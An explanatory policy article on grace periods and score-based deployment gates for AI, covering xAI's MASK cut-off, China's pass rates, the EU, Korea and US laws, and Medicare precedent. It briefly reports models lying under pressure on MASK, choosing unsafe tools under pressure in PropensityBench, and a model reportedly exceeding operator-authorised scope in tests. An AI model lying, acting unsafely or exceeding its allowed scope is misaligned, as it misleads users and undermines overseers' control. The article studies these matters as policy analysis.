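# Grace periods before penalties or deployment limits based on AI evaluation scores

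## What a score-based gate is and what a grace period postpones

A score-based gate is a rule that uses an evaluation score to determine whether a developer may deploy an AI system, must restrict it, or faces a penalty. Like an emissions limit for cars or the pass mark in a driving test, it turns a worry about danger or competence into a comparison between a score and a threshold. Rule-makers often leave some time between adopting a rule and enforcing it. A grace period is any such interval before the first penalty or restriction. In one kind, the reporting period, developers run the test and the scores become public, but no penalty or restriction follows.

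Suppose a developer wants to release a model called Larch, but a rule bars general release of any model that completes 120 or more of a set of 200 computer-intrusion tasks. Larch completes 123. The test is three months old. Nobody has yet checked whether models that do well on it also do well against real networks, or run it ten times on one model to see how much the score varies. A strict official would block the release because 123 is more than 120. A sceptical one would say that three tasks on an untried test are a weak reason to keep a product off the market, and that the regulator should publish the score and spend a year finding out how good the test is. It is hard to choose between them without first examining the parts of the rule.

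### The parts of a gate

Larch's rule has five parts. The property of concern is what worried the rule's writers, presumably that Larch would help someone with little skill break into a company's network. The test stands in for that property and consists of the 200 tasks and the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and limits under which the model attempts them. The cut-off is 120. The decision rule specifies how to compare the score with the cut-off, including whether to use one run or the average of ten, whether to use the developer's own figure or an outsider's, and whether to allow a margin for error. The consequence might be a fine, a ban on release, or release to vetted customers only.

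Any of these five can be wrong on its own, but the link between the property and the test deserves the most suspicion. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, separates what a test can measure directly from what it can't. Arithmetic accuracy can be measured directly by giving the model sums, and a model that gets them right can be used as a calculator. "Intelligence" can't be measured directly, and the ability to break into networks probably can't be either. Developers' policies often describe the property without specifying the test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades those policies, criticises one developer for defining a dramatic acceleration of AI research in numbers without indicating how it would measure one.

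A rule-maker who does name a test still has to decide which part of the danger to test for. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, looks at three common measures: how much hazardous knowledge a model has, how often it refuses, and how harmful its answers are. Knowledge alone can overstate the risk, because a model may know a great deal about pathogens and refuse to share any of it. A model that refuses nearly everything may still give usable help the few times it answers, so refusal rate alone can understate the risk. The harm measure covers only the answers the model gives. None of the three makes up for what the others miss, and adding them together makes no sense because they are in different units. Gates based on different measures will therefore hold back different models, even if the rules cite the same danger.

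### Too high and too low

Larch ran into a capability trigger, a gate that acts when a system scores too high on a dangerous ability. A safety floor is a gate that acts when a system scores too low on a required behaviour, such as refusing requests for malware. A test that underestimates a model has opposite effects at the two gates. If the harness for the intrusion test supplies clumsy tools, a model that could manage 150 tasks might record only 110, and the trigger does not stop its release. If the graders of a refusal test mistake polite deflection for compliance, a model that refuses well fails the floor. Its developer then does expensive, needless work before release, but the public is no worse protected.

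For a safety floor, the dangerous error is a score that is too high. The likelier errors seem to be the dangerous ones for both capability and safety tests. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that proving the absence of an ability is difficult, so capability tests may miss a good deal. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models simulated access to dangerous tools and recorded what they chose to do as pressure increased. Models with low rates of unsafe choices on standard tests (2.2 per cent for OpenAI's o3, 7.8 per cent for o4-mini) had far higher rates under pressure, up to 59.3 per cent. A safety floor based on the standard tests would have passed them comfortably, though these are models from 2025 and the figures may not carry over to newer ones.

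### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same system gives the same score. The National Academies' *Tests as Measurements*, a chapter on school tests that decide promotion and graduation, gives the example of a student who takes a reliable test twice and gets very similar marks. If Larch completes 123 tasks on Monday and 117 on Thursday, with nothing changed in between, the rule bans it on Monday and allows it on Thursday.

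Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that the rule bases on it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes a hiring system that predicts how long employees stay in a job. When the system predicts a short stay, an employer concludes that the applicant lacks diligence and rejects her. Even if the forecast is accurate and consistent, it doesn't measure diligence, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers.

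Shepard (2016) reports that the consensus definition of validity in educational measurement combines the interpretation of a score with its use, and specialists in the field no longer treat validity as a property of a test alone. According to the National Academies, each new purpose needs its own validation. Larch's score of 123 might be good enough to justify a closer look at the model but not nearly good enough to justify fining its developer. Only the consequence differs between these two cases, and a grace period postpones the consequence.

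Validity is relatively easy to establish for software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, an example given by Mukundan and colleagues. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and researchers could compare the software's results with ophthalmologists' diagnoses. Even so, that comparison only supports the claim that the software detects the disease, and using it to guide treatment in a particular clinic needs further evidence. AI evaluation often lacks a trusted reference like the ophthalmologists' diagnoses. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) left out one standard check, agreement with an already validated measure, because no such measure exists for the properties it examined.

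### Computing power, risk and scores

A rule can use the amount of computation spent on training instead of a score. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. Heim and Koessler explain why such compute thresholds are attractive: a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and it costs little to calculate. A company that rents out the computers can check it without learning the developer's secrets, and a developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.

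But training compute is only an indirect measure of potential harm. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that the EU's threshold is fixed, while the compute used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. It also finds that all the jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' own figures, so outside checks are possible but not yet done. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that existing thresholds ignore inference, the computing a model does to answer.

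At the other extreme, a rule could set a limit on risk itself. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one kind of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm done by each success. The model's contribution is the difference between this quantity with the model and without it. With invented figures, 10,000 attempts at a 2 per cent success rate and $50,000 a time come to $10 million, and a model that lifts the rate to 3 per cent adds $5 million. A limit in these terms takes in things that no test of the model contains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) complains that capability thresholds often neglect the threat landscape, that is, who is out there and what they are attempting. An able model in a world with few attackers may do less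 damage than a mediocre one in a world with many.

The parameters are hard to estimate. For cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of worldwide losses of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they describe their parameter values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a very imperfect one.

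Capability scores sit between compute counts and risk estimates. They come from the finished model, including its later training and tools, so they can register gains that a count of training operations misses, and they don't require a guess at how many criminals will attempt misuse. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability thresholds an effective compromise for this reason. The Forum is an industry body of frontier developers, who would be subject to any threshold a regulator picked, but the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it. Scores also have drawbacks. A test needs a model to run on, so it can't give any warning before development begins. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the result, and outsiders struggle to verify it. The choice of test matters as well, since a specialised system can be dangerous while doing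 badly on general benchmarks, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes. Heim and Koessler would use compute first, to find the models worth examining, and then capability tests to help decide which safeguards a model needs, so the most expensive decisions would depend on the least settled measurement.

### Four arrangements with one name

The term "grace period" is used for at least four different arrangements. For example, Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations under California Consumer Privacy Act on cybersecurity audits*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, marks a set of rules as "in grace period" from 1 January 2026, the day they entered into force.

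A grace period may postpone the duty itself. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Effective and compliance dates* (2019) made its payday lending rule effective on 16 January 2018 but gave lenders until 19 August 2019 to comply with some sections and until 19 November 2020 to comply with others. Under a gate of this kind, Larch's developer does not have to run the test yet.

A grace period can also postpone only the fines, while the duty applies at once. Kiplinger's *Regulators Give Firms Grace Period for Health Law* describes six months in which American regulators would not penalise employers and insurers who were working to comply with certain new health-insurance rules. Under this kind of grace period, Larch's developer would break the rule by releasing the model but would not be fined.

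During a reporting period, the developer must run the test, and Larch's score of 123 appears on a public register alongside everyone else's. The developer can still sell Larch without breaking any rule.

Finally, a violator may get time to fix the violation. Several American states' privacy laws include such "cure periods". NAI, an advertising-industry association, explains in *Comparing U.S. Comprehensive State Privacy Laws* that the state notifies the company of an alleged violation and cannot begin formal enforcement if the company remedies it in time. Cure periods usually last 30, 60 or 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clock Is Ticking on State Privacy Law Cure Provisions* (2025). They start separately for each violator, whereas the other three arrangements follow the rule's own schedule.

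Only the reporting period is designed to produce information about the measure. Postponing the duty produces no scores unless developers volunteer them. Postponing fines may produce some if the duty includes testing, but those developers are already required to stay below 120, so it will be hard to separate the quality of the test from their efforts to comply. During a cure period, the regulator learns which models failed, but no one learns which models the test wrongly passed, and those are the main concern for a capability trigger.

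A register of scores from a reporting period will show how many models score close to the cut-off and, if the rule requires more than one run, how far results vary between runs. But the register alone can't establish whether Larch's score of 123 tasks means it can break into a real network. Somebody has to compare the scores with other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the same models or records of actual incidents.

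### For and against waiting

The case for a reporting period is that there has not been time to establish whether a three-month-old test is reliable enough for the rule that depends on it. If scores near the cut-off move by six tasks from one run to the next, developers will pass or fail partly by luck, and it is better to learn this from a public register than from a lawsuit over the first fine. Stanford HAI warns that people already make high-stakes decisions about regulation and deployment based on questionable readings of benchmarks. When the evidence doesn't support the claim an institution is relying on, Mukundan and colleagues recommend that it narrow the permitted use or gather more evidence. A reporting period does both, since scores are used only to inform the public while more data are collected. Developers also learn their scores while there is still time to build safeguards.

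The case against a grace period is that Larch stays on the market throughout. If the score of 123 was right, people with little skill have had a year of help with break-ins, and if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall them. The Frontier Model Forum itself favours setting thresholds before development because safeguards against severe harms may take a lot of money and time to prepare. The regulator may not learn much during the year, either. *Frontier AI Auditing* cautions that a metric that works today may work less well a year from now, so a regulator could finish validating the test just as it stops being useful. Where no trusted measure exists to compare the scores with, twelve months of scores will not create one. A score too unreliable to justify a fine may also be the best evidence anyone has that a model is dangerous. Meanwhile, developers who would have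 held back their own models see a competitor release one that scored 123, and Anterola and colleagues expect companies in that position to face pressure to match the weaker standard.

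## Which AI rules turn on scores, and which allow time first

Rules like the one that caught Larch, which set one threshold on one test, are rare. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published the clearest example in August 2025 and had dropped it by the end of June 2026. A Chinese national standard sets several pass rates. Other large developers describe worrying abilities in words rather than scores, and laws in the European Union, South Korea and American states mostly base duties on the computation used to develop a model, its developer's revenue or how the model is used. Many of these rules allowed time before enforcement began, but they rarely delayed the consequence of a score.

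### xAI's two cut-offs

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, made deployment depend on two numbers. A model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a public benchmark called MASK. It also had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries in a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Both are safety floors, since a model fails by behaving badly too often. xAI set no later date for either to begin, so there was no grace period at all.

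MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without that pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch blog, gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a would-be visitor asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model gets the same question in a separate conversation, without the marketing role. If it answers no there but tells the visitor yes, MASK counts that as a lie.

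The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it. Refusals and evasions don't count as lies, so a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have met the limit even if it told the truth less often than it lied. According to the critique, Grok 2 lied on 63 per cent of items and was honest on 14 per cent, with evasions and similar responses making up the rest.

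Six days after publishing the framework, xAI issued a safety report for a new coding model. The report, *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. The table compares that figure with the others published by xAI and by Microsoft, which offers some Grok models to its customers.

| Model and mode | MASK dishonesty rate | Compared with the limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|
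| Grok 4 (released before the framework) | 43% | Below |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Above |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Below |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Above |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 27%, on a modified MASK | Below |
| Grok 4.20, multiple agents | No score | Unknown |

xAI released the coding model anyway. Its model card suggests that the high rate may come partly from safety training that teaches the model to answer everything except clearly malicious requests. It adds that the result raises no serious concerns, because the model is meant for coding and xAI didn't expect wide use of it as a general assistant. That would be a fair point if the cut-off had applied only to general assistants, but the framework stated it for deployment without any such condition, as the critique points out. The same card also concedes that people can use the model for general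 chat, and gives this as the reason for repeating most of the tests that xAI had run on Grok 4.

The framework's last section allows for exceptions, because the expected benefits of some kinds of release may outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. Its example is a model with dangerous hacking skills that is given to trusted defenders. The model card doesn't cite this exception or mention the cut-off. The framework specified a property, a test and a cut-off, but said very little about who could grant an exception or what would follow from a breach, and in practice nothing followed.

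xAI's framework also didn't specify which mode counts when a model can run with or without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can skip its reasoning step when a customer wants the quickest possible answer. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue page, lists a dishonesty rate of 0.47 with reasoning and 0.63 without, and it recommends turning reasoning on. The model therefore passed with reasoning and failed without it. A regulator who copied xAI's rule would have to choose which mode to score before the first model arrived, or every developer would submit its model in the mode that scored better.

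xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, looks much better at first sight, with a rate of 0.27 against 0.43 for Grok 4. xAI puts this down, tentatively, to better instruction-following. But it measured the rate on a modified version of MASK, and a limit chosen for one version doesn't automatically suit another. The model also has a second mode, in which several agents work together, and xAI has no MASK score for it because the benchmark's instructions interfere with those that each agent receives. xAI offered both modes to the public.

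Outsiders were even less able to check the other cut-off. According to the Grok 4.20 card, an input filter refuses "almost all" direct requests about restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but the card gives no rate. The coding model's card gives an answer rate of 0.00 on a broader set of harmful requests, which is encouraging but isn't the test that the framework specified. According to the critique, xAI also never said whether the limit of 1 in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Because the limit is so low, a few answers either way could also change the result.

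### How the numbers went away

The first revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, repeats both cut-offs word for word, along with the promise to add more thresholds tied to other benchmarks. The next revision, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, has no numerical cut-offs and doesn't mention MASK. It still refers to risk tiers, safety margins and whether a model has reached a threshold, but doesn't say where any threshold lies. It says the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the evaluations were.

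The new framework gives no reason for the change, and xAI doesn't seem to have given one elsewhere. xAI may have rewritten the framework from scratch to fit the code of practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, since the document borrows much of the code's vocabulary. But the code can't have required xAI to remove the numbers, because it calls for measurable risk tiers from its signatories.

The change has some merit. MASK was a poor choice for this purpose. According to the critique, a model's willingness to say false things on instruction has almost nothing to do with whether it would pursue goals of its own, and even a good benchmark would be a weak guide to that. A decision based on many kinds of evidence could be better than one based on a bad test. The new version is also firmer in one respect, since xAI says it will proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, though xAI makes that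 judgment itself. In August 2025, anyone with the framework and the model card could see that the score of 71.9 was above the limit of 50, but the 2026 version has no figure that readers could use to show that a release breaks the rules.

xAI had withdrawn numbers before. The critique reports that an earlier draft, which xAI never put into effect, contained example thresholds for tests of dangerous abilities, and that the August version left them out. By then Grok 4 was scoring well above the draft's thresholds for hacking. The critique suggests an innocent explanation, that xAI may have thought the tests no longer showed anything useful about danger at that level. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer dropped a threshold because the test was no longer useful or because its model had failed a valid test. A reporting period with a fixed end would at least make that question public.

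### China's pass rates

China's numerical requirements apply closer to market entry. Under the country's Interim Measures on generative AI, services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, explains that a technical document from early 2024 supplies the standard for this assessment. The document is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee.

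For the assessment, the provider writes a bank of test questions covering 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination and the disclosure of trade secrets. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The provider has to reach that figure three times, with the answers judged once each by people, keyword searches and a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories.

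A separate test measures refusals. The provider draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The provider then draws 300 more from a bank of questions the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. Without the second limit, a model could pass by refusing everything. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a model can't pass by refusing every political question.

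Training data must also meet pass rates. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, 96 per cent must be clean. When software checks at least a tenth of the data, 98 per cent must be clean.

On the document's own terms, a provider that misses one of these rates doesn't fail outright, but records the item as "does not conform", explains why, and sets out what it has done and how it plans to meet the requirement. If it conforms on only some items, the report concludes that it has partially met the requirements. The provider submits the report as part of its filing with the authorities, who use the document as a reference for judging how safe the service is and have some discretion in deciding. The filing matters a good deal commercially, because a company that builds a service on someone else's foundation model must choose one that has been filed.

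The successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), is a full national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025. Its main text still requires the 90 per cent rate. The refusal rates of 95 and 5 per cent are now in an appendix marked "for reference", although under that appendix a provider who misses any of the expected results is non-compliant. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

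The agencies issued the new standard on 25 April 2025 and it took effect on 1 November, just over six months later. This grace period postponed the duty to comply. It wasn't a reporting period, since neither document's transparency rules require providers to publish their scores. The main figures of 90, 95 and 5 per cent were already in the 2024 document. In principle, officials could have learned a lot from the assessment reports they received in between. But each provider writes its own test questions, so a comparison of two services' scores would reflect differences in the questions as much as differences in the models.

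### Thresholds in words

Most Western developers avoid numbers of this kind. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, compares twelve developers' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It defines the policies' capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The main difficulty is recognising when a model has reached such a point.

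Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have defined their thresholds for biological weapons in terms that a test score alone cannot settle, such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe". The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy covered models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon. OpenAI's policy covered models that give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's critical capability levels refer to help that adds to expected harm on a severe scale.

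The companies run many tests. OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and then investigates more closely, sometimes by having experts try to misuse the model. An internal group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a similar sequence, from early-warning evaluations to a broad analysis of the model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas, and it says it applies safeguards before a model reaches the critical levels. Under policies like these, Larch's score of 123 out of 200 tasks would be one piece of evidence among many. A good result in a trial with real novices might outweigh it, and so might a finding that the harness was clumsy.

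Because the developer judges the evidence as a whole, no single faulty test can block a harmless model or clear a dangerous one, and the developer can replace an outdated benchmark without rewriting its policy. However, the developer is judging its own model. Two honest teams could disagree about whether the same evidence shows "meaningful" help, and a team under commercial pressure could easily settle on the more convenient answer.

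Developers have also kept control over what happens after a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI had previously said that it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk, but Fortune (2025) reported that it had revised its policy and would now consider releasing even a "critical" one if a rival had already released a similar model. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported that month. In the terms of the last section, both companies changed the consequence but kept the property and the tests the same.

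A developer can still stop a release on its own judgement. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised during internal tests. OpenAI had a great deal of money at stake, no law required it to hold the model back, and there was no grace period. The reported reason was a pattern of behaviour rather than a score that missed a published threshold, so outsiders can't tell how often the model exceeded its scope, how often it would have been allowed to, or whether a slightly better model would pass.

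A reporting period would add little for thresholds like these. For years, developers have published many of their scores when they release a model, and no single score triggers a penalty. But without a cut-off, nobody can use those scores to find out how often a proposed rule would have been wrong.

### The EU: benchmarks as one criterion

The EU's AI Act comes closer to using scores than most laws. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in that class if its training compute is above a threshold. The European Commission can also put a model in the class after weighing criteria listed in an annex to the Act. These include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the number of users, and benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, but the Act doesn't specify a benchmark or a required score.

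A high score can therefore help to bring a model under heavier supervision, but it doesn't keep the model off the market. Under that supervision, the developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If the Commission's own evaluation raises serious concern, it can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission decides case by case whether to do so.

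The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025. Fines for breaking those duties, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, could not begin until 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office also said that during the first year it would treat companies that had signed the code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they hadn't yet carried out all the code's commitments.

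Of all the delays in frontier AI law, the year from August 2025 comes closest to a reporting period. Developers had to test, nobody could fine them, and the signatories of the code had agreed to report to the AI Office on how they assessed and reduced risks. An attentive regulator could have learned which tests developers trust and how much the results vary. But there was no public register of scores, and because the Act sets no cut-off, the year couldn't show how many models a given cut-off would have stopped. The fines that began in August 2026 apply to developers who break their duties, withhold information or refuse the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate, but not for a bad result alone.

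Systems that the Act classifies as high-risk because of their use, regardless of their scores, got a longer delay. Software that screens job applicants is one example. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved their duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for one group and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for another. The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards for companies weren't ready. This resembles the argument for validating a test before enforcing it, but the standards cover entire procedures rather than a single test. The EU also postponed the duties themselves, so providers don't have to produce results in the meantime that would show whether the standards work.

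### South Korea's year without fines

South Korea promulgated its AI Basic Act in January 2025, and the act took effect a year later, on 22 January 2026. Its duties depend on the type of AI, the field where it is used or the compute used to train it, rather than on test scores. Providers of generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label its output. Operators of "high-impact" systems have duties because those systems are used in fields such as health care and lending. Safety duties for the largest models depend on a training-compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10^26 operations.

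The government then announced that it would impose no fines for at least another year, to give companies time to adjust. The duties still apply during that time, so the Korean delay is similar to the American health-insurance rules in the last section. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), so the grace period matters more to a large developer as a sign of the government's patience than for the money it saves.

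### American states: a company's own rules become binding

California was the first American state to act. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than its predecessor, SB 1047. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but even it left the risk to judgement and specified no score.

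SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its main duties on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), the law took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following on other dates. Newsom had signed it at the end of September, so developers had about three months to prepare.

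SB 53 doesn't specify what numbers a developer's framework should contain, but it lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation, which can include a developer's failure to follow its own framework. xAI's December 2025 framework states that it complies with SB 53, and it contained both cut-offs when the law took effect two days later. For the next six months, xAI's own score limit might therefore have had legal force, because a Grok model that scored above 50 per cent on MASK could have exposed the company to a penalty under state law.

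It is uncertain how much force the numerical limits had, because the December version kept the clause under which benefits can outweigh the risk that a benchmark identifies, and xAI's lawyers would have cited it. The only model card from that period with a MASK figure, for Grok 4.20, reports 27 per cent, which was within the limit, so the question didn't arise. SB 53 also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. The June 2026 framework doesn't explain why xAI removed the numerical limits.

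Whatever xAI's motive was, a law of this kind gives developers a reason to be vague unless it also requires measurable thresholds, because the state can check a number much more easily than "overall judgment." A reporting period, which California's law lacks, might weaken that incentive by letting developers publish a number and see how their models fare before it could expose them to penalties.

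New York followed with the RAISE Act, which also covers large developers based on their computing power and revenue. It requires them to publish their safety plans and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the state settled the final text in spring 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq, and WXXI News reports that developers must register from November 2026. Developers therefore have about a year after the signing before the full requirements apply, and they don't have to report any scores in the meantime.

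*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington research institute, finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why the laws contain so few numbers. If legislators copy company practice, and companies describe their thresholds in words, the laws will too.

### Federal bills: penalties for refusing the test

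Congress hasn't passed a law of this kind, but proposals are pending. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that didn't take part couldn't deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. The bill attaches no penalty to a bad result, so Larch's developer could submit the model for testing and release it even if it completed 123 of the 200 tasks.

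Unlike the other laws, the bill would require testing first and leave the consequences until somebody had looked at the data. The department would collect results from every large developer under one programme and use them in recommending a permanent system of oversight to Congress. This differs from a reporting period mainly in that the government might not publish the results, and no cut-off would take effect at the end. Compulsory testing would also cover the developers with the most worrying models, who have the best reason to stay out of a voluntary scheme.

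*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes other federal proposals from a single week in early June 2026: a White House executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework a day later, and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. OpenAI was thus helping to shape the rules for its own evaluation, much as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud had done as members of TC260's drafting group in China.

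### What the delays postponed

The table brings the rules together. "Score" here means a result on a specified test with a cut-off.

| Rule | What triggers a duty or restriction | What had to wait, and until when | Did a score count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's framework, August 2025 | Two benchmark rates | Nothing; dropped by 30 June 2026 | Yes |
| China's standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Offering a generative AI service to the public | The standard, until 1 November 2025 | Yes, as evidence in a filing |
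| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Being a general-purpose model; more duties for systemic risk | Fines, until 2 August 2026; older models' duties, until 2 August 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use | Duties, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Generative output, field of use, or compute | Fines, until at least January 2027 | No |
| California's SB 53 | Compute and revenue | Most duties, until 1 January 2026 | Only if the developer's own framework uses one |
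| New York's RAISE Act | Compute and revenue | Duties, until 1 January 2027 | No |

None of these delays was a period for reporting scores before a cut-off applied. The two rules with cut-offs had either no waiting period or one in which nobody published results, and the laws with long waiting periods had no cut-off to try out. Legislators included those long periods to give companies time to hire staff, write documents and set up procedures. That is a good reason for a delay, but it is different from doubt about whether a test works, so the fact that such delays are common doesn't show that governments have tried a reporting period and found it useful. There are slightly more precedents outside frontier AI. New York City's law on hiring software requires employers to publish the results of bias audits without setting a pass mark, and schools, hospitals and car makers have been subject to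 published scores for much longer.

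## What happened when scores were published before they counted

Medicare, the American public health insurer for people aged 65 and over, has a rule very similar to a reporting period. It must publish hospitals' results on a measure for at least a year before the care it will reward or penalise begins. The European Union required car makers to test new models on the road for about sixteen months before any on-road limit applied. New York City's law on hiring software also requires publication, but no limit is due to follow. Hospitals and cars are very different from frontier AI, but they have scores from before and after consequences began, which frontier AI lacks.

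### Medicare: paying for data, then for results

Under its Inpatient Quality Reporting programme, Medicare at first paid slightly more to hospitals that submitted their quality data, whatever the results, and published the results on a website, Hospital Compare. Congress created the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing programme in 2010, and in October 2012 Medicare began to raise or lower its payments to about 3,000 hospitals according to their scores. GAO's *Hospital Value-Based Purchasing* (2015), an evaluation by Congress's audit office, covers scores from 2005 to 2014, both before and after they affected payments.

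*Measure selection under the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires Medicare to post data on each measure for at least a year before a performance period for that measure begins. A performance period is the span of care that Medicare later scores for payment, so hospitals see published figures well before the measure affects their payments. The rule sets no condition on what the data must show, so a measure that produces strange results all year still meets the requirement.

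To pay hospitals by result, Medicare deducted 1.5 per cent from the payments concerned in fiscal year 2015 and gave back an amount that depended on each hospital's total score. The median bonus that year was 0.32 per cent, for a hospital that earned back 1.82 per cent, and the median penalty was 0.26 per cent, for one that earned back 1.24 per cent. On each measure, a hospital gets credit for its level or its improvement, whichever is better. There is no single cut-off, so a hospital whose score slips by a point loses a little money, whereas Larch's developer goes from a full release to none when the model completes 120 tasks instead of 119.

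GAO compared trends before and after October 2012 and found no apparent shift in any of the programme's measures that it could examine. Patients' ratings of their care continued to rise slowly. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack continued to fall, while deaths from heart failure and pneumonia stayed roughly level. Most measures outside the programme followed similar paths, but readmissions, which had their own penalty scheme, fell from about 2010.

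For designers of AI rules, the most useful part of the evaluation concerns process measures, which record whether staff took an accepted step, such as choosing a suitable first antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia. The median hospital's scores rose for years while Medicare only paid hospitals to report results and published them. By the time payment depended on the scores, they were at or close to 100 per cent. AI evaluators call this saturation, meaning that leading systems score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Medicare nevertheless gave process measures 70 per cent of the total score in the first year. It cut their weight to 20 per cent by 2015 and planned to cut it to 5 per cent by 2017.

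Hospitals improved when the public could see their scores, before anyone threatened them with a penalty. Publication may have caused the improvement, but GAO's data can't establish that, because the evaluation had no comparison group of similar hospitals that kept their scores private. Officials also told GAO that private insurers and other schemes were pushing them in the same direction, and that they couldn't tell which of their actions were responses to Medicare's programme.

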